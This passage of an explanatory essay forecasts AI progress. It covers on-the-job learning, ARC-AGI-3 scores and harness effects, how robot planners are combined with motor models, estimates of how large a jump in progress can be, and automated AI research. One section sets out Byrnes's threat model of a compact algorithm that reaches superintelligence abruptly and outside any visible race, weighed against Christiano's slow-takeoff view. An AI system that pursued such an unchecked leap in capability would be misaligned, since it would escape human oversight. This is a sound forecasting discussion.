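The size of the human genome limits how much evolution can have supplied. The genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or at most 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up more than a thousand times as much. So evolution could pass on an excellent way of learning and some useful assumptions, but not a large store of facts. The objection suggests that the way the brain is built is part of the reason children learn so much from so little, but it doesn't remove the puzzle of how they do it.

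For a forecast about work, it makes more sense to compare an adult with a fully trained model when both start an unfamiliar job. Greenblatt thinks the model's disadvantage is one of degree. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning, but that models gain less from each adjustment and are worse at judging the outcome for themselves. He expects developers to compensate with practice environments, more computing power, and lessons that one copy learns and every copy then uses, though these shared lessons won't help with Ana's drawer.

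### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this kind of efficiency. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first in 2019. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that presents the third test, reports that the best competition score on the first rose from about 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024, when test-time training was responsible for the gain. A harder version followed in 2025.

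The paper also says that models probably got round both tests because developers had trained them, deliberately or not, on many similar puzzles. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the code numbers that ARC puzzles use, although nobody had told it the code.

The third test, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, most of which the designers kept private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a pointer. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what the player had to discover in earlier ones.

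The score rewards learning from few actions. If a typical successful first-time human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a limit on the credit for using fewer actions than the person. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this only means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

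In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. With the second harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that machines would still need more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

### What the two scores say about model and harness

Both of Astra's scores come from the same model. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, preserves Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long histories. The table shows the scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

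| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

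OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, when it studied the poor results of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

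But the harness can't account for the whole improvement. On the private games with the official harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With memory preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the private games, which are harder. So a better model and a better memory each made a large difference, and the widely repeated comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% combines both effects.

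Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism fits some hand-built harnesses, such as one from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. It does not fit the adapter, because preserving reasoning and condensing history are general features that OpenAI also uses in its products.

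Neither harness changes the model's weights, so Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can learn something unfamiliar from its context alone, about as efficiently as a person. Astra also took good notes, inventing a compact shorthand for each game's objects, rules and unfinished plans. But people spent a median of about seven minutes on each attempt, the rules never changed, and nothing learned in one game had to be useful in the next. The games are therefore a good test of how the helper would learn in its first few minutes in Ana's kitchen, but a much weaker test of how it would be doing by week five.

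### Do notes suffice, or does AI need a new way to learn?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks that ideas close to today's may be enough. In a 2025 interview quoted by Khoja and Hiscott, he suggested training models specifically to learn from their context, and perhaps updating their weights while they do so. Khoja and Hiscott expect that a breakthrough will be needed, about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024 but smaller than the pretrained transformer. Patel sees no obvious way to fit continual learning into current models, and Behrouz and colleagues want to redesign the network. Some researchers go further and think that a learning algorithm more like the brain's has yet to be discovered.

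The case for notes is strong when the lessons are facts and preferences, such as which client dislikes phone calls. Much office work is like this, and a model can use a fact in its context far better than one that O'Neill and colleagues trained into its weights. The case is weak for skills like the saxophone, the drawer and perhaps an editor's sense of timing. Known methods can already teach some such skills through practice, as Physical Intelligence has done with its robots. But nobody has convincingly shown a model that does this month after month, in one job after another, without losing what it learned earlier, and if there is a conceptual gap, it is here.

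Existing results can't settle the matter. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores of 63.1% for an agent that carries learned weights from game to game and 20.5% for a harness that rewrites its own notes and skills. But developers report these scores themselves, and the two systems differ in too many ways for the gap to mean much.

Video editing for a single client would make a better test, because taste is hard to write down. Over six months, three copies of one model and several human newcomers would get the same jobs and the same feedback:

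1. The first copy starts afresh every day.
2. The second keeps its full history and its own notes.
3. The third also retrains every night on the day's work, with old examples mixed in.

Each month the client would rate the videos without knowing who had made them, and the researchers would retest the models' older skills. If the second copy improved as much as the people did, notes and long context would be enough for this kind of work. If it levelled off while the third copy kept improving and retained its old skills, the obstacle would be engineering. If the third copy also stalled, or improved only by losing old skills, and neither a larger model nor more computing helped, the case for a new learning algorithm would be much stronger.

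The researchers could then give the second copy's notes to a human editor who had never met the client. If she quickly matched the editors with six months' experience, the notes contained the know-how, and a model that had failed with the same notes would need to get better at using what it reads. If she did no better than any other newcomer, the notes left out what mattered, as in Patel's saxophone class.

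## Combining the three abilities in one system

A robot that combines abilities developed separately, such as stirring lentils, catching its own mistakes and coping with interruptions, might still fail to cook a meal because it has to use them at the same time. If someone tells it not to add chilli while it is stirring, it has to work out whether it has already added some, and it has to keep stirring while it thinks or the lentils will burn.

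### Two thousand commands in ten seconds

A controller that issues 200 commands a second has 5 milliseconds for each. If a reasoning model spends ten seconds working out what went wrong with the soup, the arm needs 2,000 commands in the meantime. A robot holding an onion can stay still during that time, but one that is pouring boiling stock or is in mid-stride can't safely stop.

A large model can't finish its computation in 5 milliseconds, and a model small enough to do so stores much less knowledge. Robot developers therefore usually run two models at once, a slow one to choose the robot's actions and a fast one to control its movements.

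In the system that Figure's *Helix* introduced in 2025, the two models communicate through a list of numbers:

1. The slow model, with 7 billion weights, processes camera images and a spoken or written request 7 to 9 times a second. It condenses whatever matters for the task into one list of numbers, called a latent vector, and stores it in shared memory.
2. The fast model, with 80 million weights, reads the newest images and joint positions along with whatever vector is in memory. It sends out 200 commands a second for the head, torso, wrists and fingers.
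3. The fast model never waits for the slow one, so it uses each vector for between 22 and 29 commands.

The fast model is therefore always following a slightly old plan. Figure builds the same delay into training so that the model learns to combine an old plan with current observations.

In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, also from 2025, the slow model (the planner) passes sentences to the fast model (the action model) instead. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather, then sends an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks this into movements lasting a few seconds each. The planner watches the result and decides when to send the next instruction.

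If the planner sends the action model a sentence, developers can read it, and they can replace the planner without retraining the action model. But a sentence is a poor way to specify how hard to pull a sticky drawer. A vector can carry that kind of detail, but if the robot reaches for the wrong jar, developers can't read the vector to find out why.

### When the plan is out of date

The fast model has current images, so it can follow the onion if it rolls, but it can't change the goal. If Ana says "not that jar", the gripper keeps moving towards the jar until a new plan arrives. In Helix a new plan takes a fraction of a second, but harder judgments take longer. Suppose the planner needs two seconds to conclude from an image that the robot has picked up the jar. If the jar slips out after one second, the conclusion is false by the time the planner finishes, and the robot starts the shaking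 motion over the soup with an empty gripper.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) measured this problem by replaying recordings of real robots and counting each answer only from the time it would have arrived. Models often answered too slowly, and their "stale success predictions" soon became irrelevant.

The developers also tested two planners with the same action model on eight long tasks, such as sorting rubbish by local rules and a nine-step job with blocks and a drawer. One planner was an ordinary Gemini model, and the other had extra training in physical reasoning.

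| Cause of failure | Ordinary planner | Planner trained for robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model couldn't do the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Changing the planner halved the failures. The action model itself also made fewer errors, although it had not changed. The better planner may have given it instructions that were easier to carry out, or the difference may be chance. Either way, combining a good general model with a good motor model did not guarantee a good robot. On these tasks, the action model alone, reasoning in writing before it moved, scored at most 44% of the available credit, while the better pair often scored nearly 80%.

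The planner's successor plans the next step while the robot is still doing the current one. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it scored 91.3% at finding the moment in a video when something important happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 40 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds about 38 millilitres, enough to overflow a nearly full cup. The new planner was worse at judging how much of a task the robot had finished, choosing the correct fifth of the task 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A designer would do better to use the fast model to monitor the level in the cup and the planner to decide who gets the coffee.

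### The integration problem

The question of how to combine different abilities is older than these robots. In a 2006 AAAI symposium paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*, the cognitive scientist Nicholas Cassimatis called it the *integration problem*. A person can use probability, memory and logic in a single train of thought, but the best models of each at the time relied on very different computational methods.

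The jar of white crystals shows why this is hard. One program estimates a 70% chance that it holds salt. Another contains the rule "if it is salt, add a spoonful", which needs a yes or a no. A designer can join them by counting anything above 60% as a yes, but then the second program treats the salt as certain, and the doubt that could have led the system to ask Ana is lost. A third program, which stores past evenings, may have a record of the salt in a blue jar, but someone has to decide how much that record should change the 70%.

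Cassimatis imagined a system that could discuss a person's schedule as well as a human assistant could. It would have to combine sound, grammar, meaning and social cues within milliseconds, and he expected that building it would very likely take powerful new ideas. He was partly right, because the speech models that now handle all of these in one network, though less well than a good assistant, depend on large-scale pretraining and the transformer. But those ideas made it unnecessary for many purposes to connect a logic program to a probability program, rather than showing how to do it, because one network learned to do some of both kinds of reasoning.

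Some critics argue that no system people assemble by hand will become autonomous. The designer of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, decides which features of a floor matter, what each sensor reading means and what counts as clean. These choices suit the homes the designer had in mind, but a new kind of task has requirements they don't cover, so the designer has to rework the robot. A general system, they conclude, must be able to inspect and reprogram much of itself.

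This argument is strong against hand-written rules but weaker against today's robots, because their designers choose only the outline and training fills in the rest. For example, the planner in Gemini Robotics 1.5 can send instructions about objects that no designer listed. But the critics also objected that developers switch learning off before they deploy a system, and that is still largely true. If Ana's robot needs a kind of memory in week five that its design lacks, it can't add one itself.

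### One network for everything?

A single network trained on everything would avoid hand-built connections. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* argues for this on physical grounds, since lifting a pan shifts a robot's balance and taking a step changes what it can reach. With separate controllers for walking and handling, the robot has to walk, stop, steady itself, reach, grasp and then walk again. In Helix 02 the fast model controls the whole body, and a new network with 10 million weights keeps it balanced, issuing commands 1,000 times a second. That network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure calls the result a single neural system, but it still has three layers running at three speeds, now joined without hand-written control.

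Training everything together can also damage the language model. A new motor network starts with random weights and makes large errors. If the training program also uses those errors to adjust the language model, it may overwrite what the model learned earlier, which is another form of catastrophic forgetting. Physical Intelligence reported "a significant loss of pre-trained knowledge" from this kind of training in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). *LabVLA* (2026), a paper on laboratory robots, reports that motor training made its model worse at following instructions and at identifying rare instruments.

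Physical Intelligence's remedy is *knowledge insulation*. The motor network can read the language model's internal state, but the motor network's errors change only its own weights. The language model learns about movement separately, by predicting the same movements written as a series of codes. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) says that the company's first model, π0, became worse at following language, while its insulated successor, π0.6, did not. Physical Intelligence described language following as still far from perfect even with insulation, probably because patterns in the robot recordings sometimes lead the model to ignore a person's request.

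Insulation also blocks useful information, since the motor network's errors show which details the language model should pick out. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by training driving models with and without insulation, and with and without the movement codes, while keeping the rest of the design the same. They then repeated the experiment with robot manipulation. The table shows the results of removing the insulation and training both parts together from the start.

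| Test | With movement codes | Without movement codes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the path in recorded drives | Little difference | Error about 25% lower |
| Driving in a simulator | About 17% more progress along the route | About 40% more |
| Robot manipulation | Better | Better |

In the first test, the model only predicts a path on recorded drives, so its mistakes don't change what it sees next, as they do in the simulator and would in a kitchen. With the movement codes, insulation looked harmless in the first test but harmful in the simulator, so developers who used the codes and tested only on recorded drives would have missed the harm.

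Hancock and colleagues also kept ordinary image-and-language examples in about half the training batches. Their result therefore supports training the parts together while continuing to train the old skills. It doesn't show that a robot trained this way would still converse well, because driving further along a route is little evidence of conversational ability. Their language model was also small, with about 2 billion weights.

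There is better evidence that robots can use knowledge from a language model. When someone asked a Helix robot to "pick up the desert item", it chose a toy cactus and used the nearer hand. Figure had trained the system on only about 500 hours of robot recordings, and says it tested the system only on objects that weren't in them. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the action model made more progress on tasks with several steps when it wrote down its reasoning first. The robotics planner did about as well as comparable models on general tests that included science questions and coding, so its extra training had not obviously reduced its other knowledge.

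The evidence favours connections that a system learns over ones that people write by hand, but to act quickly, a system still needs at least one division between slow and fast parts. Information may cross that division in only one direction. In Hancock and colleagues' design, the motor network receives the language model's state, but the language model doesn't receive the motor network's. If Ana's robot had a similar design and felt a drawer jam, the part that reasons would get that information only if a camera or another sensor connected to it detected the jam. A developer could add a channel for this without needing a new idea.

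### A test of the whole

A fair test of the combination would take place in a kitchen that the robot's makers had never entered, in one unbroken run:

1. A person asks the robot to make soup, and it starts.
2. While its hands are full, at a moment its makers didn't choose, the person says, "Leave out the chilli, and could you pass me a towel?"
3. The robot puts down whatever could spill, passes the towel and goes back to the right step without salting the soup twice.
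4. The run continues until the robot makes a mistake of its own. The testers record whether it notices without being told, and whether it repairs the damage or asks for help.

To test whether a robot catches its own mistakes, testers would have to wait for it to make some, which could take many long runs if the robot is good. Knocking over a jar would create a problem sooner, but a robot that notices the jar may still miss its own mistakes. Language models often miss errors in their own work that they would catch in someone else's, and robots built on them may do the same.

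Testers should also measure each ability separately. If the robot handles the cooking, the interruption and the mistake 90% of the time each, and the abilities don't interfere with one another, it should manage all three in about 73% of runs. A result far below that would mean that combining the abilities is itself an obstacle. To find the faulty component, testers could replace individual components with a person. Google already does this by pairing its planner with a human who steers the robot remotely.

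Figure's best-known demonstration covers part of the test. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a film, released on 27 January 2026, in which a Helix 02 robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. The robot performed 61 actions over four minutes, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. Figure says it recovered from errors, but no person interrupted it or changed the task. The film is also weak evidence of reliability. If any error ended the task, a robot that got 99% of its actions right would complete all 61 about 54% of the time. At 95%, it would complete them in about one take in 23.

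Google's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, comes closer to handling interruptions. Hansen and Xu report that its planner stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed the work once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* says that users can redirect a robot in everyday language. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the system can correct itself when a step fails during tasks lasting several minutes, but that the robots still need to move faster. Together, these abilities cover most of what the test requires, but the company presents them separately and gives no success rate for a run that includes them all. Stopping when someone approaches is also much easier than understanding what that person wants changed. The planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), rules out safety-critical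 uses such as healthcare.

The clearest example of recovery comes from the previous version. A humanoid was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The model's next written thought was to pick the bottle up with the left hand. The test is meant to detect this behaviour, but this is only one example, and the developer chose it.

The difficulty of combining the three abilities looks like an engineering shortfall rather than a conceptual gap. Developers have found workable answers to the difference in speed and to the loss of language skills, and a better planner halved the failures without any change to the action model. Practice will be the main expense. Simulators don't model wet onions reliably, and simulated people are more patient than real ones, so developers will need many long runs in real kitchens with real interruptions. The case for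 a conceptual gap would become strong if a robot passed each part of the test separately but failed the whole test, and didn't improve after extensive joint training.

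## Which advances could make progress sudden

Most of the obstacles described so far look like engineering problems, which engineers usually solve gradually. But if one advance brought several years of progress at once, a forecast that extends today's trends would be badly wrong. How seriously to take that possibility depends on how large past advances of this kind have been and whether the next one would help with what machines do worst.

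### How big was the last one?

A *jump* is an advance that exceeds the earlier trend by a stated number of years of progress. If a score had been rising by *r* points a year and then gains *g* points in *t* years, the size of the jump in years is *g*/*r* − *t*. Suppose robots had been learning 10 new kitchen chores a year, and a new method adds 40 in six months. That is four years of progress in half a year, or a jump of 3.5 years.

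The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number, allows the same calculation for language models. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126.2, and the leading model of June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130.0, so the record had been rising by 3.0 points a year. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained specifically to reason, and it scored 135.8. At the old rate, that 5.8-point gain would have taken 1.9 years instead of twelve weeks, so the jump was about 1.7 years.

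The answer changes a great deal with the choice of earlier trend.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.7 years |
| The same two models, using an older edition of the scores | 3.3 | 1.4 years |
| A line through all record-setting models without reasoning training, March 2023 to February 2025 | about 6 | 0.5 years |
| A longer trend, December 2021 to April 2024, older edition | about 8 | 0.4 years |

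The first two rows differ because adding new models and benchmarks to the index shifts the old scores slightly. Both rows also start from an unusually quiet period. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 kept the record for 352 days, while the leaders since then have kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The longer trends are less sensitive to one quiet year, but the line in the third row includes models that came out after o1-preview and may have benefited from the same ideas, which would make the jump look too small. The 90% range for o1-preview's score is also wide, from 132.2 to 139.3, which would put the jump in the first row anywhere between 0.5 and 2.9 years.

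The index's units are arbitrary, but multiplying every score by ten would not change the size of the jump in years, because the earlier rate would also be ten times higher. Stretching only part of the scale would change it. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the score. When the index came out, for instance, 5 more points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. A critical forum post, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, and going from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The estimate of half a year to two years is therefore about as precise as this case allows.

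Reasoning models gained more from faster progress after o1-preview than from the initial jump. Their records have risen by 14 points a year. When o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. By June 2026 the gap would have been about 18 points if non-reasoning models had kept improving at their old rate. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of that gap, and faster progress for the rest.

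Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this pattern on four measures. For three of them, the best fit was a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast, though other accelerating curves also fitted well. Those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The cause is hard to isolate because developers started using more reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and longer written reasoning at around the same time. An earlier Epoch AI analysis even dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview.

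### Large jumps are rare

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on some measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The project's founder, Katja Grace (2020), reports that the search covered 37 technological trends and, besides those ten, found five clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

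Large jumps are probably much rarer among all technologies than the ten found in 37 trends would suggest, because the researchers started from around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt. Many of these came from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019), who are far more likely to suggest the atomic bomb than the washing machine. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls jumps of more than about ten years rare. It also reviews arguments that AGI would be an exception and finds them uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

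Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look larger in slow fields. Discover Magazine describes early nuclear weapons as a jump of about 6,000 years. That figure is so large partly because chemical explosives had improved so slowly that even a modest gain would have counted as centuries of progress. AI improves quickly, so even a large jump equals only a few years. Ten years at the index's old rate of about 6 points a year would be some 60 points, well over the 36 points that separate GPT-4 from Claude Fable 5, the record-holder of June 2026. An overnight gain as large as all the progress between those two models would therefore fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Its study is good evidence against a jump of decades, but it is of very little use for forecasting jumps of two or three years.

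### Where the algorithmic gains came from

Benchmark scores can rise because of better ideas or bigger computers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of ideas by estimating how much less computing a newer training method needs to match an older one. Earlier researchers had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient by this measure between 2012 and 2023.

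Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and replaced its components one by one with older versions. Most of the newer components had each reduced the computing needed for training by less than half. Before 2017, the leading type of language network was the LSTM, which reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer, together with the newer components, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

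That left most of the 22,000 unexplained until the researchers compared the two kinds of network at different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The table extends this to the computing budgets of 2023. Because the gains multiply, the shares are on a logarithmic scale, where two successive tenfold gains count equally.

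| Source of the gain | Times more efficient | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Balancing model size and training text better | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

The figure of 352 is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2023. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and the study leaves out better training data and reinforcement learning. Still, the first two rows made up more than half of the total when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the measured difference in scaling by 25%. The finding that very few ideas produced most of the gains is more reliable than the exact shares.

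The transformer's 352-fold gain came gradually, so it doesn't show that progress depends on rare, sudden breakthroughs. When the transformer appeared in 2017, its advantage was smaller on the computers of the time, and it grew over the following years as developers spent more. Even if the whole gain had come at once in 2023, it would have been worth about 3.6 years of growth in computing at fivefold a year. That would have been extraordinary in AI, but much smaller than the atomic bomb's 6,000 years.

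The next idea of this kind might arrive more abruptly, because the computers needed to exploit it already exist. Suppose the advantage of a new design doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. A laboratory tests it with a ten-thousandth of its largest computing budget and finds that it halves the computing needed, a useful but unremarkable gain. At full scale, the same design would cut the computing needed by a factor of 32. That is equivalent to more than two years of growth in computing, and the laboratory could get it in a single training run. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this dependence on scale also makes such ideas hard to recognise, because in a small test they look like many others. Some might even look worse than the designs they would replace.

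### Steady progress can look sudden to an employer

A machine can become useful suddenly even if none of its abilities jumps. Suppose a job requires three abilities, and a failure in any of them ruins the job. If the machine succeeds at them 95%, 95% and 30% of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes 27% of jobs (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30). Raising the weakest ability to 95% brings this to 86%.

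The table spreads that improvement evenly over five years. The last column shows a job that needs the weakest ability five times, for example when a helper has to remember five things about Ana's kitchen.

| Year | Weakest ability | Success if the job needs it once | Success if the job needs it five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 43% | 39% | 1% |
| 2 | 56% | 51% | 5% |
| 3 | 69% | 62% | 14% |
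| 4 | 82% | 74% | 33% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 70% |

An employer who needs four in five jobs done properly would not use the machine in year four but would in year five. In the last column, a researcher who tested only whole jobs would see almost nothing for two years, then a rise from 5% to 70% over the next three. A researcher who measured the weakest ability separately would have expected the rise.

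This also determines which advances matter. While the weakest ability is at 30%, improving it by 10 percentage points adds 9 points to the success rate in the third column. Improving one of the others by 10 points, if that were possible, would add less than 3. A major advance in mathematics would therefore do very little for a helper that forgets everything from one week to the next.

Real jobs, though, need more than three abilities, and one weakness can hide another. If a fourth ability is at 40%, fixing the third raises overall success only to 34%. Developers of driverless cars ran into this problem repeatedly. A car that can't stay in its lane never gets far enough to show whether it can handle a fire crew waving traffic around a hose. A forecaster who has identified the weakest ability should expect that fixing it will reveal another weakness.

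### Ranking the candidates

An advance would make progress sudden if it removed an obstacle shared by many jobs, developers could immediately afford the computing it needed, and it reached users quickly. The table ranks the main candidates by these three criteria. The ranking is a judgment, since nobody has measured most of the factors it depends on.

| Advance | Obstacle it would remove | Computing needed | Speed of spread |
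|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lasting learning on the job, without forgetting | The tenth job goes no better than the first | Moderate per customer, large in total | Months |
| 2. A dependable reward for work without an answer key | Models can't judge open-ended work well | Large, but affordable for a few companies | Months to a year |
| 3. Better memory and tools in the harness | Agents lose track of long tasks | Small | Days to weeks |
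| 4. World models that learn manual skills from video | Too few robot recordings | Large | Years, because users need robots |
| 5. Fingers that feel, and a way to learn from them | Work done mainly by feel | Unknown | Years, because factories must build them |

Lasting learning comes first because almost every job involves local knowledge and today's systems are so weak at acquiring it. The benefits might also compound, since each month of work would make the system more useful. The main doubt is cost, because a company with a million customers might have to keep and update a million slightly different models. It could reduce the expense by changing only a small set of weights for each customer.

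The second advance would affect nearly as much work, but only if the resulting skill carried over between fields. The computing looks affordable. The best agent on the long computer jobs of OSWorld 2.0 costs $72 an attempt. At that price, one round of training on 10,000 jobs, with 16 attempts at each, would cost about $11.5 million.

Better harnesses can produce large, sudden gains, as when two memory settings nearly tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3. They rank third because they only bring out abilities the model already has, so they tend to remove only narrow obstacles.

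Rivals copy software quickly. DeepSeek released R1 just 130 days after o1-preview. R1 scored higher on the index, at 139.7, and anyone could download it. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of open models appear to tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. Still, one company could probably keep a software advance to itself for only months, rather than decades. Fast copying shortens the lead of whoever makes the advance, but it makes the jump more sudden for the economy as a whole.

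### Could one compact algorithm change everything?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety and studies how the brain learns, thinks this ranking leaves out the most important candidate. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that a small group could discover the brain's basic way of learning and go from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence with very little further research.

Byrnes bases his argument on the human brain. Human brains invented language, science and industry without examples to copy, whereas language models learned from what people had already written. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, also has a broadly similar structure throughout, which suggests that it uses one general learning method for sight, speech and planning instead of thousands of specialised ones. The genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so the method must be fairly compact.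 It must also run on modest hardware, since a brain uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. Byrnes has estimated that 10^14 operations a second would probably be enough, which a high-end gaming graphics card can perform.

Until the crucial pieces are in place, Byrnes expects such a system to do worse than language models at everything anyone would pay for, so few people will notice or fund it. Once they are in place, he expects it to overtake both language models and people quickly. He guesses that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. Thirty researchers could complete the upper end of that range in a year.

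Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on people's preferences, made the opposite case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that almost anything people want to build has a slightly worse version that is easier to build. If the worse version is nearly as useful and many people are trying, somebody will build it first. An AI that transforms the economy over several years should therefore come before one that transforms it in a year. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" version would mean growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever sustained.

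People often object to Christiano that chimpanzees have brains similar to ours, only smaller, yet they haven't built anything close to a city. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, so a small change could make a huge difference to that ability. AI companies, by contrast, compete directly on usefulness and pick up small improvements as they go. The index supports him for language models. The record has changed hands about every seven weeks, so a model slightly worse than the best has nearly always been on the market.

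That record is much weaker evidence against Byrnes, because he expects his system to come from outside the race that the index measures. A better objection for Byrnes is that Christiano's principle fails when the slightly worse version is useless. For example, uranium just below the critical mass doesn't make a slightly weaker bomb. If a learning algorithm with one piece missing learns almost nothing, nobody will sell it, so no series of steadily improving products will give warning.

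There are several reasons to doubt that intelligence is like this. The transformer was simple enough to describe in a short paper, yet its largest gains took years and enormous amounts of computing to appear. Animals with much simpler brains than ours learn useful things, so the brain's method seems to work in partial forms. With the Winograd schemas, people wrongly inferred from human common sense which idea machines must be missing. And even a perfect copy of the brain's learning method would start out knowing nothing. If it ran 100 times faster than a brain, it could get through ten years of experience in about five weeks, but only in simulation or by reading, because physical processes would still take as long as they do now.

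Christiano's view fits the known history of AI better, but Byrnes's can't be dismissed, because people learn far more than machines from the same amount of experience and nobody has explained why. A forecaster should therefore treat a brain-like algorithm as a separate, less likely route, rather than assume the main trend will be slightly faster. An early sign of such an algorithm would be a system that used modest computing power and learned many unrelated tasks from about as much experience as a person needs, even if it wrote worse essays than a chatbot.

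### AI that does AI research

AI could also speed up the search for every other advance by doing some of the research. If research goes *m* times as fast for a year, the field ends that year *m* − 1 years ahead of the old trend, so tripling the speed would put it two years ahead.

AI companies report that they are rapidly automating their own work. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. By the company's own index, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. In its later figures, agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human intervention. All these numbers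 come from companies that sell the models, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings in its index.

Even if such shares are accurate, AI speeds up research as a whole by less than one might expect from them. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole goes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast.

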